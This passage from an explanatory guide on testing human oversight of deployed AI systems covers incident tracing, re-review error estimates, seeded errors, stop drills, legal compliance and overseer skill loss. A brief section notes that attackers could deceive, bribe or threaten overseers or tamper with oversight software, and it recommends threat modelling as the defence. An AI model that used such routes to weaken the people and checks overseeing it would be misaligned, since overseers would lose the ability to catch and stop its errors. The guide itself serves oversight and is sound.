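Suppose software in a benefits office began to misread payslips on 3 March. A caseworker corrected one the next day and reported the fault to the supplier on 5 March. The supplier's staff discussed it at their weekly meeting on 12 March and told the office on 13 March, and the office stopped the software within an hour. The wait for the meeting took up seven of the ten days, so training the caseworker or improving the stop button would have made little difference. The office should require the supplier to pass on such reports the same day. It can then send a similar report without warning to check that the new route is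 faster.

An organisation with no incident to trace can use one from its provider or from another of the provider's customers. It should also ask why it has none, because if a busy system has gone a year without a reported fault, people may not be reporting the faults that occur.

### Independent re-review

In an independent re-review, someone outside the team rechecks a random sample of the outputs the team accepted. This reviewer should record an answer before seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Unlike seeding, re-review measures how the team handles errors the system actually makes.

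Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in a month, and reviewers correctly override 150 of them. A second reviewer examines 500 of the 9,850 accepted outputs and finds five errors, or 1%. This suggests that about 98 errors got through, so the team caught 150 of roughly 248, or 60%. Because the estimate is based on only five errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 82%. Even 82% is far below the 95% that the loan team promised. If the same team had caught 95% of its seeds, the seeds were probably too easy or too obvious.

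Re-review works only when the second reviewer can tell what the right answer is. If two experienced people disagree about 15% of cases, the organisation cannot hold a team to a 5% error limit on those cases. It should apply the limit to clear errors, such as a misread income, and have a panel discuss the disputed cases.

### Adapting the tests to who does the work

| Test | Central team | Local overseers | Supplier |
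|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Spread them over weeks, because colleagues in one room will talk about a seed | Combine several rounds before judging a site | The deployer places them without telling the supplier's managers |
| Stop drill | Check that the system stops at every site, and that sites can cope if the team does not answer | Drill each site and shift | Call the supplier at night, then stop the system without its help |
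| Incident trace | Check that reports from the sites arrived and that warnings went back | Check whether other sites heard about the fault | Compare the supplier's records with the deployer's |
| Re-review | Use local staff who know the cases | Use staff from another site | Use the deployer's staff or another firm |

The contract has to give the deployer the right to run these tests on a supplier, as described earlier.

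Local results are the easiest to misread. If ten branches receive six seeds each, one branch could miss all six and the group would still pass the 60-seed test. A single branch's result is also weak evidence, because a branch that misses 20% of errors has about a one-in-four chance of catching all six.

### Whether a test can show compliance with the law

Passing these tests does not prove that an organisation complies with the AI Act, because nobody has yet defined how effective oversight must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, the auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass without its overseers catching any errors. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a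 set period while researchers measure whether they notice errors and respond correctly. This provides better evidence, but it takes expertise in running such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether an update or a change of staff should prompt a new one.

Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Testing only in those cases would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result and still miss the problem. For example, an auditor at Cigna could have ticked a box marked "a doctor signs every denial". It would be safer to require at least a small seeded test wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

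They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. Writing down the pass mark before each test makes this harder.

Automation bias is especially difficult to prove in court. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely shows what caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that recreating the oversight process in an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. They also argue that a provider must do more than warn about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

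An organisation's own test results would help such an expert, but they could also be used against the organisation. If a bank learned in May that its reviewers missed 20% of errors and had changed nothing by December, the results would be damaging evidence. Some lawyers may therefore advise against testing, but that would be bad advice because the errors harm customers whether or not the bank measures them.

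### Loss of skill

Overseers who pass a test one year may do worse the next, because people who rely on an AI system can lose the skill they need to oversee it. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence of this loss of skill, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They add that overseers may never find out whether their decisions were right.

Seeded errors may not reveal this decline, because the system's output gives the reviewer something to react to. A more direct test is to give each reviewer 50 old cases twice a year without the output, keeping the difficulty about the same each time. A drop from 46 to 41 in one reviewer's score could be chance, but a drop from 460 to 410 out of 500 in the combined score of ten reviewers almost certainly is not.

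How much skill to preserve depends on what the overseers must do when the system stops. Radiologists would have to read scans without the tool, so they need regular practice at it. Someone who checks that invoices match orders may need much less. One day a month without AI takes up about 5% of a full-time job, and the staffing plan should allow for it.

### Protecting the oversight process

The tests so far assume that everyone involved is honest and that the information on the overseers' screens is accurate. *Secure human oversight of AI* argues that oversight gives attackers another target. They could deceive, bribe or threaten an overseer, or interfere with the software and messages that overseers depend on. An organisation's security reviews should therefore cover the oversight process as well as the AI system.

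The paper recommends threat modelling, a standard method in computer security. The organisation maps how information moves and who has which powers, lists what could go wrong, chooses protections and checks for gaps. Common protections include limited access, encrypted messages, intrusion detection and staff training. Decent working conditions also help, as the paper notes that poor ones can weaken overseers' motivation and attention. But security should not make the system hard to stop. For example, a five-minute login would undo much of what the insurer gained by letting its overseer act alone.

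### When to reorganise or stop

An organisation should decide in advance which results will make it change the arrangement. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain each bad result away.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Remote overseers keep missing errors that people on site can see | Move real-time review to local staff |
| Several sites discover the same fault separately | Move the search for patterns to a central team |
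| Everyone acts promptly, but the stop still comes too late | Give the power to stop to whoever sees the danger first |
| Misses rise when queues are long or shifts are ending | Add staff or reduce the number of cases |
| Scores on cases without AI fall across the team | Retrain the team and schedule regular work without AI |
| A supplier catches the seeds but fails re-review, reports faults late or obstructs tests | Take the task back or change supplier |
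| Nobody in-house can judge the supplier's decisions | Take back enough cases to rebuild that knowledge |
| The stop control fails, or overseers still miss serious errors after the changes above | Stop using the system |

The organisation should not leave a dangerous system running while it reorganises, and the duty to suspend under Article 26 may apply. For less serious problems, the organisation could restrict the system to easily reversible decisions.

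Working without AI has risks too. If the loan team still misses 20% of errors after retraining and with more time per case, the bank should test staff on old applications without the system before it returns to manual decisions permanently. If they make more serious mistakes on their own, the bank will need a better system or better-trained staff, and may have to lend more slowly until it has them.
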